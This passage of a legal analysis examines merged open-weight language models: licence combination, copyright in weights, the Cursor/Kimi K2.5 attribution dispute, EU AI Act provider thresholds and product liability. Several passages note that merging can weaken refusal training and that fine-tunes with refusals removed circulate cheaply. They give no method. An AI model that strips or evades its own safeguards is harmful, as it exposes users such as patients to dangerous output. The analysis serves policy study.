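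Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich approach stretches "reproduction" far beyond its purpose and undermines the exception for data mining. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question, but perhaps not soon. In an opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026), an Advocate General who advises the court, takes the view that using works to train a language model involves reproducing them, though he calls some of these views provisional. He advises the court not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

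Applying the Munich test to a merged model means prompting M and checking what it recites. A lyric that the shared base had memorised would probably survive in M, because both parents were built from that base. A text that only B had memorised might be lost when the merge halves B's changes, but if it stays recognisable, that could be enough for infringement after the Suno ruling. The court held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers partly because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the model's design. The hobbyist chose neither, but on the court's reasoning could still infringe by storing M and offering it to the public in Germany.

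Memorisation may also be the firmest basis for a copyleft claim over a merged model. *Forget Me Not*, by Emanuilov and Margoni, examines models that memorise open-source code. If M could reproduce a substantial part of a GPL program, the programmer would have a claim based on ordinary copyright in that code. The medical team would gain nothing from that claim, however, and the usual remedy would be damages or an order to stop distributing M. A court would be unlikely to put the whole model under the GPL.

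### Copyleft without copyright

If copyright does not protect weights, a copyleft licence on them becomes "relatively meaningless", as Henderson and Lemley put it. The GPL treats a work as "based on" another only if modifying the earlier work requires copyright permission, so M would not be "based on" A. The hobbyist could publish M on any terms or none. B's ban on commercial use would also fail, unless the licence binds the hobbyist as a contract. Copyright would still cover the program code and documentation that come with a model.

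The medical team would lose its copyleft, but the hobbyist couldn't use copyright to restrict M either. Anyone who obtained the file could copy, change and merge it, which is much of what copyleft is for. But the medical team couldn't make anyone share. A company could merge A with its own model and keep the weights on its servers, or publish the merged weights and withhold the recipe and the training data. The ordinary GPL also lets a company keep modified software on its servers without sharing it, because the licence's duties begin only when someone passes on a copy. Developers who object to this use a stricter version called the AGPL.

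The answer may also vary by country, even though people all over the world can download M from the same web page. An American court could find that A's licence does not apply to M, while a British court could apply the rule on computer-generated works and find that the licence does apply.

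## How licence terms combine when models are merged

The hobbyist can't give people more permission to use M than the makers of A and B gave the hobbyist. If A's licence allows commercial use and B's forbids it, M can't be used commercially. If one licence requires a notice and the other requires a credit, M needs both. The base model's licence also applies, because both parents contain its weights. Combining licences usually just makes the list of conditions longer, but some licences conflict with each other, so nobody can comply with all of them.

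A licence can bind the hobbyist through copyright, if copyright protects weights at all, or as a contract. Many model developers rely on both.

### What counts as a derivative

The older licences, including the GPL, Apache 2.0 and CC BY-NC 4.0 (the Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use), leave this question to copyright law. Apache 2.0, for example, defines a derivative as an "original work of authorship" based on the licensed one. If copyright doesn't protect weights, M probably falls outside all three definitions.

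Licences written for AI models often include their own definition of a derivative. Google's terms for Gemma 3 include any modification of Gemma, any work based on it, and any model trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. OpenRAIL, a family of licences that ban a list of harmful uses and allow the rest, has almost the same definition. Neither sets a minimum share, so a merge that is 1% Gemma is a derivative. A model trained on Gemma's output can also be one, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights. Copyright doesn't cover everything in these definitions, so a developer would need a contract to enforce them in full.

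Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Meta makes users accept its licence before they download Llama from its Hugging Face page, but someone who downloads a merge from a hobbyist's page never sees that form. If the hobbyist left out the Llama licence, the downloader has agreed to nothing, and Meta has a contract claim only against the hobbyist. Henderson and Lemley see a further problem in the United States, where federal copyright law can override contract claims that only try to control copying.

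The table compares eight licences.

| Licence | What it covers | Notices and names | Limits on use | Terms for the next recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | "Derivative works", undefined | Licence copy, attribution file, "Built with Llama" display, model name starting with "Llama" | Acceptable use policy; separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | The Llama licence goes with the model |
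| Gemma 3 | Modifications, works based on Gemma, and imitations trained on its output | Licence copy, notice file, changed files marked | Prohibited use policy | The same limits, as an enforceable term |
| OpenRAIL-M | Much the same as Gemma 3 | Licence copy, existing notices, changed files marked | List of banned uses | The same limits, as an enforceable term |
| Apache 2.0 | Original works based on the licensed one | Licence copy, existing notices, changed files marked | None | Modifier's choice for their own changes |
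| MIT | Copies and "substantial portions" | Copyright notice and licence text | None | Modifier's choice for their own changes |
| GPL-3.0 | Works that needed copyright permission | Licence copy, existing notices, dated note of changes | None | The whole work under the GPL, with source |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Adaptations that needed copyright permission | Credit, link to the licence, note of changes | Non-commercial only | Any terms that let recipients comply with the original |
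| OpenMDW 1.1 | "Any portion" of the materials | Licence copy and notices of origin | None | Modifier's choice for their own changes |

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW is the newest of the eight. Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in August, in *For Approval*. The licence grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, which is useful when nobody knows which of these protects weights. It places no conditions on a model's outputs. A user who sues for infringement over the licensed materials loses the licence, unless the other side sued first. NVIDIA has adopted OpenMDW for 19 models, and Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* extends it to every compressed copy the company publishes.

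OpenMDW doesn't define a derivative. Its one condition applies to anyone who distributes "any portion" of the materials. Averaging changes most of A's weights, so someone could argue that M contains no portion of A. The argument is unlikely to matter, because complying only requires keeping a text file in the folder.

A dispute during the review matters more for merges. Chestek (2026), also in *For Approval*, objected that OpenMDW would impose its terms on other people's code included in a developer's release. Dolan replied that a provider can grant only the rights it holds or can pass through. On that reading, the hobbyist couldn't free B from its conditions by putting an OpenMDW label on M. The licence also makes each user responsible for clearing other people's rights, so the company would bear the risk of the hobbyist's mistake.

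### M with a non-commercial parent

Suppose B's licence is CC BY-NC 4.0, A's is Apache 2.0, and the base model's licence is as permissive as A's. These terms are compatible, and the hobbyist may upload M because sharing a model for free as a hobby is non-commercial. The hobbyist must credit B's maker, link to B's licence, state that M is a modified version, and include A's licence and notices. The simplest label for M is CC BY-NC 4.0, with a note about A.

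The most likely mistake is to label M Apache 2.0 because A has that licence. B's maker never agreed to commercial use. If copyright protects B, the company would infringe by copying M into its product, even if it believed the label.

The company therefore can't use M in its product. CC BY-NC defines commercial use by its purpose, so the company can't give the product away to attract customers either, and even testing M for a future product is risky. The company could ask B's maker for a separate commercial licence or use A on its own. Buying a licence from the hobbyist wouldn't work, because the hobbyist has no commercial rights in B to sell.

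If copyright doesn't protect B, B's maker would have to rely on contract. CC BY-NC makes that difficult because it expressly doesn't restrict anything people could lawfully do without its permission. A custom licence that people had to accept before downloading B would give B's maker a better claim, but only against people who accepted it.

### A GPL parent on a Llama base

Now suppose the base is Llama 3.1, A is still labelled Apache, and B's maker has chosen GPL-3.0. Both labels are already misleading, because A and B consist mostly of Meta's weights and their makers can license only their own changes.

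B's maker can publish B without breaking the GPL, because the GPL doesn't bind the person who grants it. The hobbyist has to obey both licences. The GPL requires them to release all of M under the GPL and to impose no "further restrictions" on anyone who receives M.

| Llama condition | Can the hobbyist meet it under the GPL? |
|---|---|
| Include the Llama licence and attribution file | As notices, probably; as binding terms, no |
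| Display "Built with Llama" and start the name with "Llama" | Doubtful; the GPL allows required credits but not a required name |
| Follow Meta's acceptable use policy | No, this is a further restriction |
| Separate licence for the largest companies | No, for the same reason |

Under the GPL, anyone who can't satisfy both the licence and their other obligations may not pass the work on at all. The hobbyist can therefore make M and use it privately but can't publish it. The GPL would also let the company merge A and B itself and run the result on its own servers, but the company would still have to follow Meta's policy and display "Built with Llama".

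There are two ways around the problem. B's maker could add an exception that allows merges with Llama weights, as some programmers do for libraries. Or the hobbyist could publish only the MergeKit configuration file, which contains no weights, and let users download A and B and merge them themselves.

Naming rules can clash even without the GPL. The licence from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires anyone who uses its model to train or improve another to begin the new model's name with "MiniMax". Meta requires "Llama" in the same place. Someone who fine-tuned Llama on text generated by MiniMax's model would arguably have to begin the new model's name with both words.

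Creative Commons no-derivatives licences let people adapt a work privately but not share the result, so a merged model cannot be shared if even one of its parents has such a licence.

### What uploaders do in practice

Many uploaders ignore these rules. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the licence labels of parent and child models on Hugging Face. The label changed in about 48,000 of 320,065 parent-child links (14.98%). When they ordered the 20 most common licences to best fit the direction of the changes, the ordering matched 84% of them.

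The changes are mostly from restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. Gemma's licence comes first in the ordering, and the labels that most often replace it are Apache 2.0 and MIT, which don't contain its use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues had expected the reverse, and suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

The trend is real but less consistent than their summary suggests. They class seven of the last eight licences in the ordering as permissive, public domain or copyleft, but one of the seven is a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The eighth is an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts uses. MIT also comes before the more restrictive Llama 3.3 licence. A changed label doesn't prove a violation, either. A fine-tuner may lawfully put Apache 2.0 on their own changes and mention Meta's terms further down the page. Each model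 has only one licence label, so there's no simple way to declare both.

In a later count, Han and colleagues found licence drift in 8.05% of fine-tuning links, about half the rate that Laufer and colleagues found for all links. Among models made with adapters, 56.67% had no licence label. Overall, 55.46% of 908,449 models had compliance risks or faulty metadata. One of the tool's eight rules flags any model whose licence is missing or unknown, so this figure is not a rate of violations.

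Moming Duan, who worked on that study, has been examining licence conflicts with colleagues since 2024, when they released a tool called ModelGo. It works out which licence terms apply to an AI project based on the project's components and what the developer did with each one, such as fine-tuning or combining it. They tested the tool on five use cases built from real components and found conflicts between licences. A separate study by Duan and colleagues, which Laufer and colleagues cite, tracked copyleft violations among about 15,000 models.

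The group blames much of the trouble on developers who apply software or content licences to models, which those licences weren't written for. It has drafted a family of model licences to replace them. Developers choose the conditions, as they do with Creative Commons, and the options include attribution, non-commercial use and responsible use. If A and B both used this family, the hobbyist would at least be comparing terms with shared definitions. However, the new family adds to the number of model licences, which the group itself considers too high.

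### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over a derivative model's licence doesn't involve a merge. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2. It didn't mention in the announcement that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer on X discovered the model's origin within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local debugging server and reading the model's internal name, which began "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

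K2.5's licence was the MIT licence with one addition. According to the text a user quoted on Hacker News, a commercial product that uses K2.5 "or any derivative works thereof" must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) had introduced the same rule for Kimi K2. Maffulli's *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025) had presented the rule to open-source licensing specialists, who use "badgeware" for software that makes users display its developer's name.

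Cursor was well over the threshold, having announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reported that Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the link to Kimi but said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base. The clause has no exception for heavily retrained models, so that share doesn't settle whether it applies. The licence also doesn't define "derivative work", so it is unclear whether Composer 2 is one.

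In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the base model.

The dispute therefore ended without a ruling, and the companies didn't publish the terms that would show whether their partnership replaced the public licence. If it did, Cursor may never have owed the display. If it didn't, naming K2.5 in a technical report wouldn't satisfy a clause about the product's interface. VentureBeat concludes that the use was commercially licensed, but that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first.

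Moonshot AI's next licence, for *Kimi-K3*, released in July 2026, covers such arrangements explicitly. It keeps the display rule but exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner". It also adds a stricter rule for companies that sell other developers access to language models. If such a company's group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 or its derivatives commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT.

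If someone merged a K3 fine-tune into another model, the second rule would apply to the merged model whatever label the modifier chose, because the rule covers "derivative works". A cloud company that trusted the label could need an agreement with Moonshot without knowing it.

Politics may affect Cursor more than the licence did. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anysphere told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

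### Whether licences can carry safety conditions

The Gemma 3 and OpenRAIL licences already require anyone who passes on a derivative to impose the same use limits on the recipient. As written, these limits would apply to the derivative and every merge made from it. Google's use policy and more recent versions of Meta's also forbid deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

These terms don't address what merging does to a model. The hobbyist who averages A and B and loses half of A's refusal training hasn't deliberately removed anything. None of the eight licences requires a modifier to test a new model or to tell anyone that its safeguards have weakened. The OpenRAIL licence on the original Stable Diffusion requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which is the closest any of these families comes to a recall duty, but it wouldn't repair M.

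Licence terms also get lost as models are modified. If 15% of derived models, chosen at random, had a different licence label from their parent, 61% of models three generations down would still have the original label. Safety terms are probably kept less often than that, because most changes are away from restrictive licences. Merging adds more chances to lose these terms, since whoever merges the models has to read several licences and then pick one label.

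Only someone who holds rights in a model can enforce its licence. For M, the rights holders are the developer of the base and the makers of A and B. Neither a patient who got a dangerous answer from M nor a regulator could sue over a breach of Gemma's use policy. Google could, but it would first have to learn that M existed, show that M contained Gemma, and find the hobbyist, who may be anonymous and has too little money to justify a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had sued for damages or a court order under such terms.

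People who want to misuse a model have even less reason to care about licence terms. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Others can download a fine-tune with its refusals already removed, like those used in Hitit and colleagues' Llama merges.

Stronger safety conditions would conflict with some open-source terms. If a licence required every derivative to pass a safety test before release, that would count as a further restriction under the GPL, so nobody could publish a merge of that model with a GPL one. The Open Source Initiative's definition also rules out bans on particular fields of use, so a developer who wants the Initiative to approve a licence, as the Linux Foundation does for OpenMDW, can't include a list of forbidden uses.

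Licences have the most effect on companies like Cursor, which have revenue, lawyers and a reputation. A company that wants to use M will often check the licence first, and a clear safety condition could at least make it ask the hobbyist for test results. Licences have very little effect on an anonymous modifier several merges upstream.

The host is better placed to deal with that modifier. Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks the terms of service its uploaders agree to, even if it owns no copyright in the weights. It could run checks like those of Han and colleagues at upload and stop the hobbyist from labelling M Apache 2.0 when the same page lists a non-commercial parent. The check would miss undeclared parents, and a person would have to review some of the results, but it would catch the most common mistake before the company downloaded the file.

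## How existing law assigns duties for modified models

None of the main AI and product laws in the EU, California or New York clearly requires the hobbyist to test M before publishing it. Most of the duties fall on the company that puts M into a product, and nearly all of them come from European law.

### The one-third rule in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and separately the general-purpose models inside them. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Its provider is whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate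 the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't specify when somebody who changes another developer's model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill that gap. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

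| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the base (7 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens) | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning M on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Averaging A and B | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The base counts as a general-purpose model because it generates text and took more than 10²³ operations to train. To cross the one-third threshold, a modifier would have to train the base on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. The hobbyist's averaging falls short of the threshold by a factor of ten trillion, and the company's fine-tuning of M on its customer chats falls short by a factor of 50,000.

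A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²² operations, is more than a trillion times the compute used to average the models' weights.

The Commission chose compute because modifying a model typically means training it on more data, so the compute used roughly tracks how much the model has changed. That reasoning suits fine-tuning but not merging, which uses no data and can still weaken a model's safeguards.

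The guidelines use the word "indicative" and call for case-by-case assessment, so the European Commission could in principle treat a merge that used little compute as a significant change. The Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

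### Whether the parents' compute counts

Training A and B took far more than 2.1 × 10²³ operations if each parent's total includes training the base model. If the hobbyist had to count B's training as part of the modification, every merge of this kind would exceed the threshold.

The annex to the guidelines adds the compute used to train the parent models to a merged model's *cumulative* total. The Act uses that total to decide whether a model has systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ operations. For ordinary models, however, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's own weights. The natural reading is that B's training doesn't count towards the one-third threshold, so the hobbyist isn't a provider.

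M is also well below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Counting the base model's compute once gives about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and counting it once per parent gives 1.26 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The guidelines don't specify which method to use. Counting it once makes more sense, because the developer used that compute only once. The choice would matter for a merge of sixteen fine-tunes, which would exceed the threshold if the base's compute were counted once for each.

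A harder case is a merge of two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Each is below the 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk, but their merge has a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a draft rule that would also have made a modifier a provider if the modification first pushed total compute past that threshold, but the final guidelines contain no such rule. The merged model could therefore be presumed to have systemic risk without anyone clearly being its provider.

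For parent models that already have systemic risk, the guidelines define "training compute" as cumulative compute. Someone could then argue that adding a second parent is a modification that used all of that parent's compute. The guidelines neither adopt nor exclude this reading.

The Commission probably did not revise the guidelines in 2026, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. In May 2026, the publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gave the date as 18 July 2025 and listed no revision. The threshold that Mayer Brown describes is also the one from 2025.

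### What the hobbyist, the host and the company owe

Even a modifier who meets the threshold has much narrower duties than the original developer. The documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data used for it. For a merge, the documentation would consist of the recipe and test results, and there would be no training data to summarize.

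The hobbyist can probably avoid these duties on another ground. Under the Act, someone places a model on the market only if they supply it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. The guidelines give uploading a model to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market, but the upload must still meet that definition. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as normally non-commercial. Somebody who publishes merges every week to attract consulting clients would have a weaker claim to be non-commercial.

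Hugging Face isn't M's provider. In the guidelines' example, the provider of a model uploaded to somebody else's repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the repository's owner. Hugging Face has duties under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and leaves it up.

Free and open-source models get a partial exemption. Their providers don't have to write the technical documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, the model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the provider can't charge for it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

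The licence conditions would exclude many models that people call open. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, so M wouldn't qualify if it carried B's licence. Limits based on the number of users also disqualify a model, which rules out the Llama licences. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

The company becomes the provider of an AI *system* by building M into a product. Since August 2026, it has had to tell users they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the marks.

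If the company uses M for emergency patient triage, the Act classes the system as high-risk. The company would then need risk management, logging, human oversight and a formal assessment before sale. The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, according to Mayer Brown.

It is less clear whether anyone is the provider of M as a *model*. If the hobbyist's upload was non-commercial, M may first reach the EU market inside the company's product. The guidelines treat the integrating company as the model's provider when the upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU. They don't address an upstream developer who was never in business.

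Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own brand on a general-purpose model should become its provider, because it is vouching for the model with its reputation. They base this on a rule that the Act contains only for high-risk systems. By their reasoning, calling the model "PromptCompany-GPT" would trigger a provider's duties, but using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not.

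### Changes too small to count

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, covers modifications below the one-third threshold. The Act doesn't specify who must update the documentation after such a modification. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though the modifier has no duty to tell the provider anything.

That inference looks weak for M. The guidelines count later development as part of the same model's life only when the provider does or commissions it, and they apply "different considerations" to changes made by others. The base model's developer may not know that M exists. It seems more likely that nobody has to document M under these rules.

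Orrick suggests that providers close the gap with contracts that include reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines. This could work for a company licensing a commercial model, but Orrick warns that a developer who added such terms to an open licence could lose the open-source exemption.

The guidelines also don't specify whether small changes should be counted together. Orrick advises a company that modifies a model repeatedly to keep a running total. The problem is worse when several teams modify the same model. If three teams in turn each trained the base model on another 3 trillion tokens, they would together use 60% of its original compute, though none would reach a third on its own.

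### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models and restricting access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

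The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Draft procedural rules would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

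The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a complaint channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The company could use it to report the base model's developer for failing to supply documentation. A complaint about the hobbyist would probably fail, because the channel is for infringements by providers. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded or merged.

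### The ban on sexual-abuse and non-consensual imagery

One AI Act rule applies regardless of how much compute a modifier used. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that, from 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban when it amended the Act in July.

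Mayer Brown divides the ban into three parts. Nobody may put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material, or without reasonable measures to prevent it, and deployers may not use a system to make it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky.

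M writes only text, so the ban would hardly affect it. The ban matters much more for image generators, many of which are merges of Stable Diffusion fine-tunes. A company that offers such a merge as a service has to add safeguards if the parent models had none. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the company, because the Act's prohibitions apply to open-source systems too.

It is less certain whether the ban covers someone who uploads only the weights. The ban applies to AI *systems*, and under the Act a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The ban may therefore not cover a person who uploads a merged image model, though it does cover a person who runs the same file behind a website. Criminal laws on such material still apply to both. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to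 Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to compare what the original and modified models do.

Their preferred method tests each model's level of ability in four broad cognitive areas and adds up the differences:

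distance = Σ |level of original − level of modified model|

Suppose the base scores 3.0, 3.5, 2.5 and 4.0 in the four areas and M scores 3.4, 3.5, 2.4 and 4.0. The distance between them is 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. If successive changes move each ability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the base, so this measure could catch the three teams that each stay below a third.

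The second method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each question has four options and both models put 70% of their probability on the right answer, on average. Two independent models would agree on the right answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If the two models actually agree 88% of the time, κ is (0.88 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.75. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show.

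The two measures can disagree because two models with identical ability profiles may get different questions wrong, which lowers κ without changing the distance. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth and because κ depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

That preference is a drawback for merges. A model that lost its refusals but kept its skill at maths and language would have almost the same ability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of those tendencies but leave this to future work.

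They also look for less demanding substitutes for testing, such as compute, cost, the amount of data or the strength of the change. Their table of modifications covers fine-tuning, distillation, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), pruning and quantization, but not merging. Their proposed experiment would also work for merging. Researchers would make merges with different coefficients, measure the change in behaviour each time, and check whether the coefficient predicts it. They would also have to decide whether to compare M with A, B or the base.

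The study sets no threshold, which it treats as a policy choice. It doesn't represent the Commission's position.

### A legal test that adds risk to compute

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second test. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed that threshold or if a structured review of the likely consequences showed a major new risk. They call this "compute and consequence scanning". It borrows from a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easy they are to notice.

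They considered two simpler rules. Treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests prove otherwise would follow the Act's focus on risk, but small firms couldn't afford the tests. Relying on compute alone would be cheap and predictable but would miss small changes with large effects. In their examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, and fine-tuning on hate speech would fail. Changing a model's weights to remove its refusals would usually make the modifier a provider, regardless of how much compute the change used.

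Their table of techniques doesn't include merging, but the test is easy to apply to M. If the hobbyist knew that B's safeguards had been weakened, a scan would flag the risk of a medical model that gives dangerous advice more readily. If B's card didn't mention the safeguards, even a careful scan could miss the problem, so the method works best when the lineage is already well documented.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. The Act's rule on substantial modification applies to high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy. They cite a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) that discusses modified models, but accept that the opposite reading can't be ruled out. Their best argument is practical. If only original developers had duties, someone could fine-tune an advanced model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

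The choice between these tests makes only a limited difference for M. A hobbyist who became a provider would only have to provide documentation and a copyright policy, and only if the upload was commercial. The duty to test for danger applies only to models with systemic risk, and M is far below that level.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work. A patient who took a wrong dose on M's advice could claim under the Directive, but someone defamed by M's output would have to use national law instead.

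The patient would sue the company first, because it made the finished product, but the makers of defective components can also be liable. The Directive's definition of a component includes software and raw materials, so B's maker couldn't avoid liability simply by arguing that merging had blended B into something else.

However, the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software. M may not count as open-source if it carries B's ban on commercial use. Even then, the hobbyist would have a defence, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market, and placing a product on the market also requires a commercial activity.

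A business that published merges could not rely on that defence. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. The relevant product safety rules determine whether a change is substantial. If they set no threshold, a change is substantial when it creates or increases a hazard and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment.

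Hacker and Holweg want the two EU laws to match, so that a new provider under the AI Act is automatically a new manufacturer under the Directive. This would work well with their own test, but with the Commission's one-third compute threshold, almost no merge could be a substantial modification, however dangerous. The Commission's guidelines also rule out using the threshold this way, because they apply only to the AI Act and not to other EU laws, "including on liability". A court would therefore have good reason to consider the hazard a merge creates and ignore the compute it used.

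The Directive lets a modifier avoid liability if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. For example, a mechanic who replaces a car's brakes can avoid liability for a defect in the engine. Someone who merges models may not have this defense, because merging can change every weight and leave no part unaffected.

Hacker and Holweg suggest tracing the cause by testing the unmodified model as well. For M, that means asking A, B and M the same questions. Suppose each answers 1,000 questions about doses. If A gets 80 wrong and M gets 78 wrong, the fault probably came from A. If A and B each get about 10 wrong and M gets 80 wrong, the merge caused most of M's errors. If a parent and the merge both contributed, the parties responsible may each be liable for the whole loss. Nobody can run this test if a parent has been deleted or if the parents are unknown.

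Poor records could also hurt the company in court. A judge can order it to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. The judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company could find it hard to rebut either presumption for a model whose origins it can't explain.

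National negligence law applies alongside the Directive, and the open-source exclusion does not protect against negligence claims. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them and failed to act. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to people who build, modify or offer generative models. If the medical team warned the hobbyist that A gave wrong doses, the hobbyist would risk liability by leaving M online without a warning, even as an unpaid volunteer.

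### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws in hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

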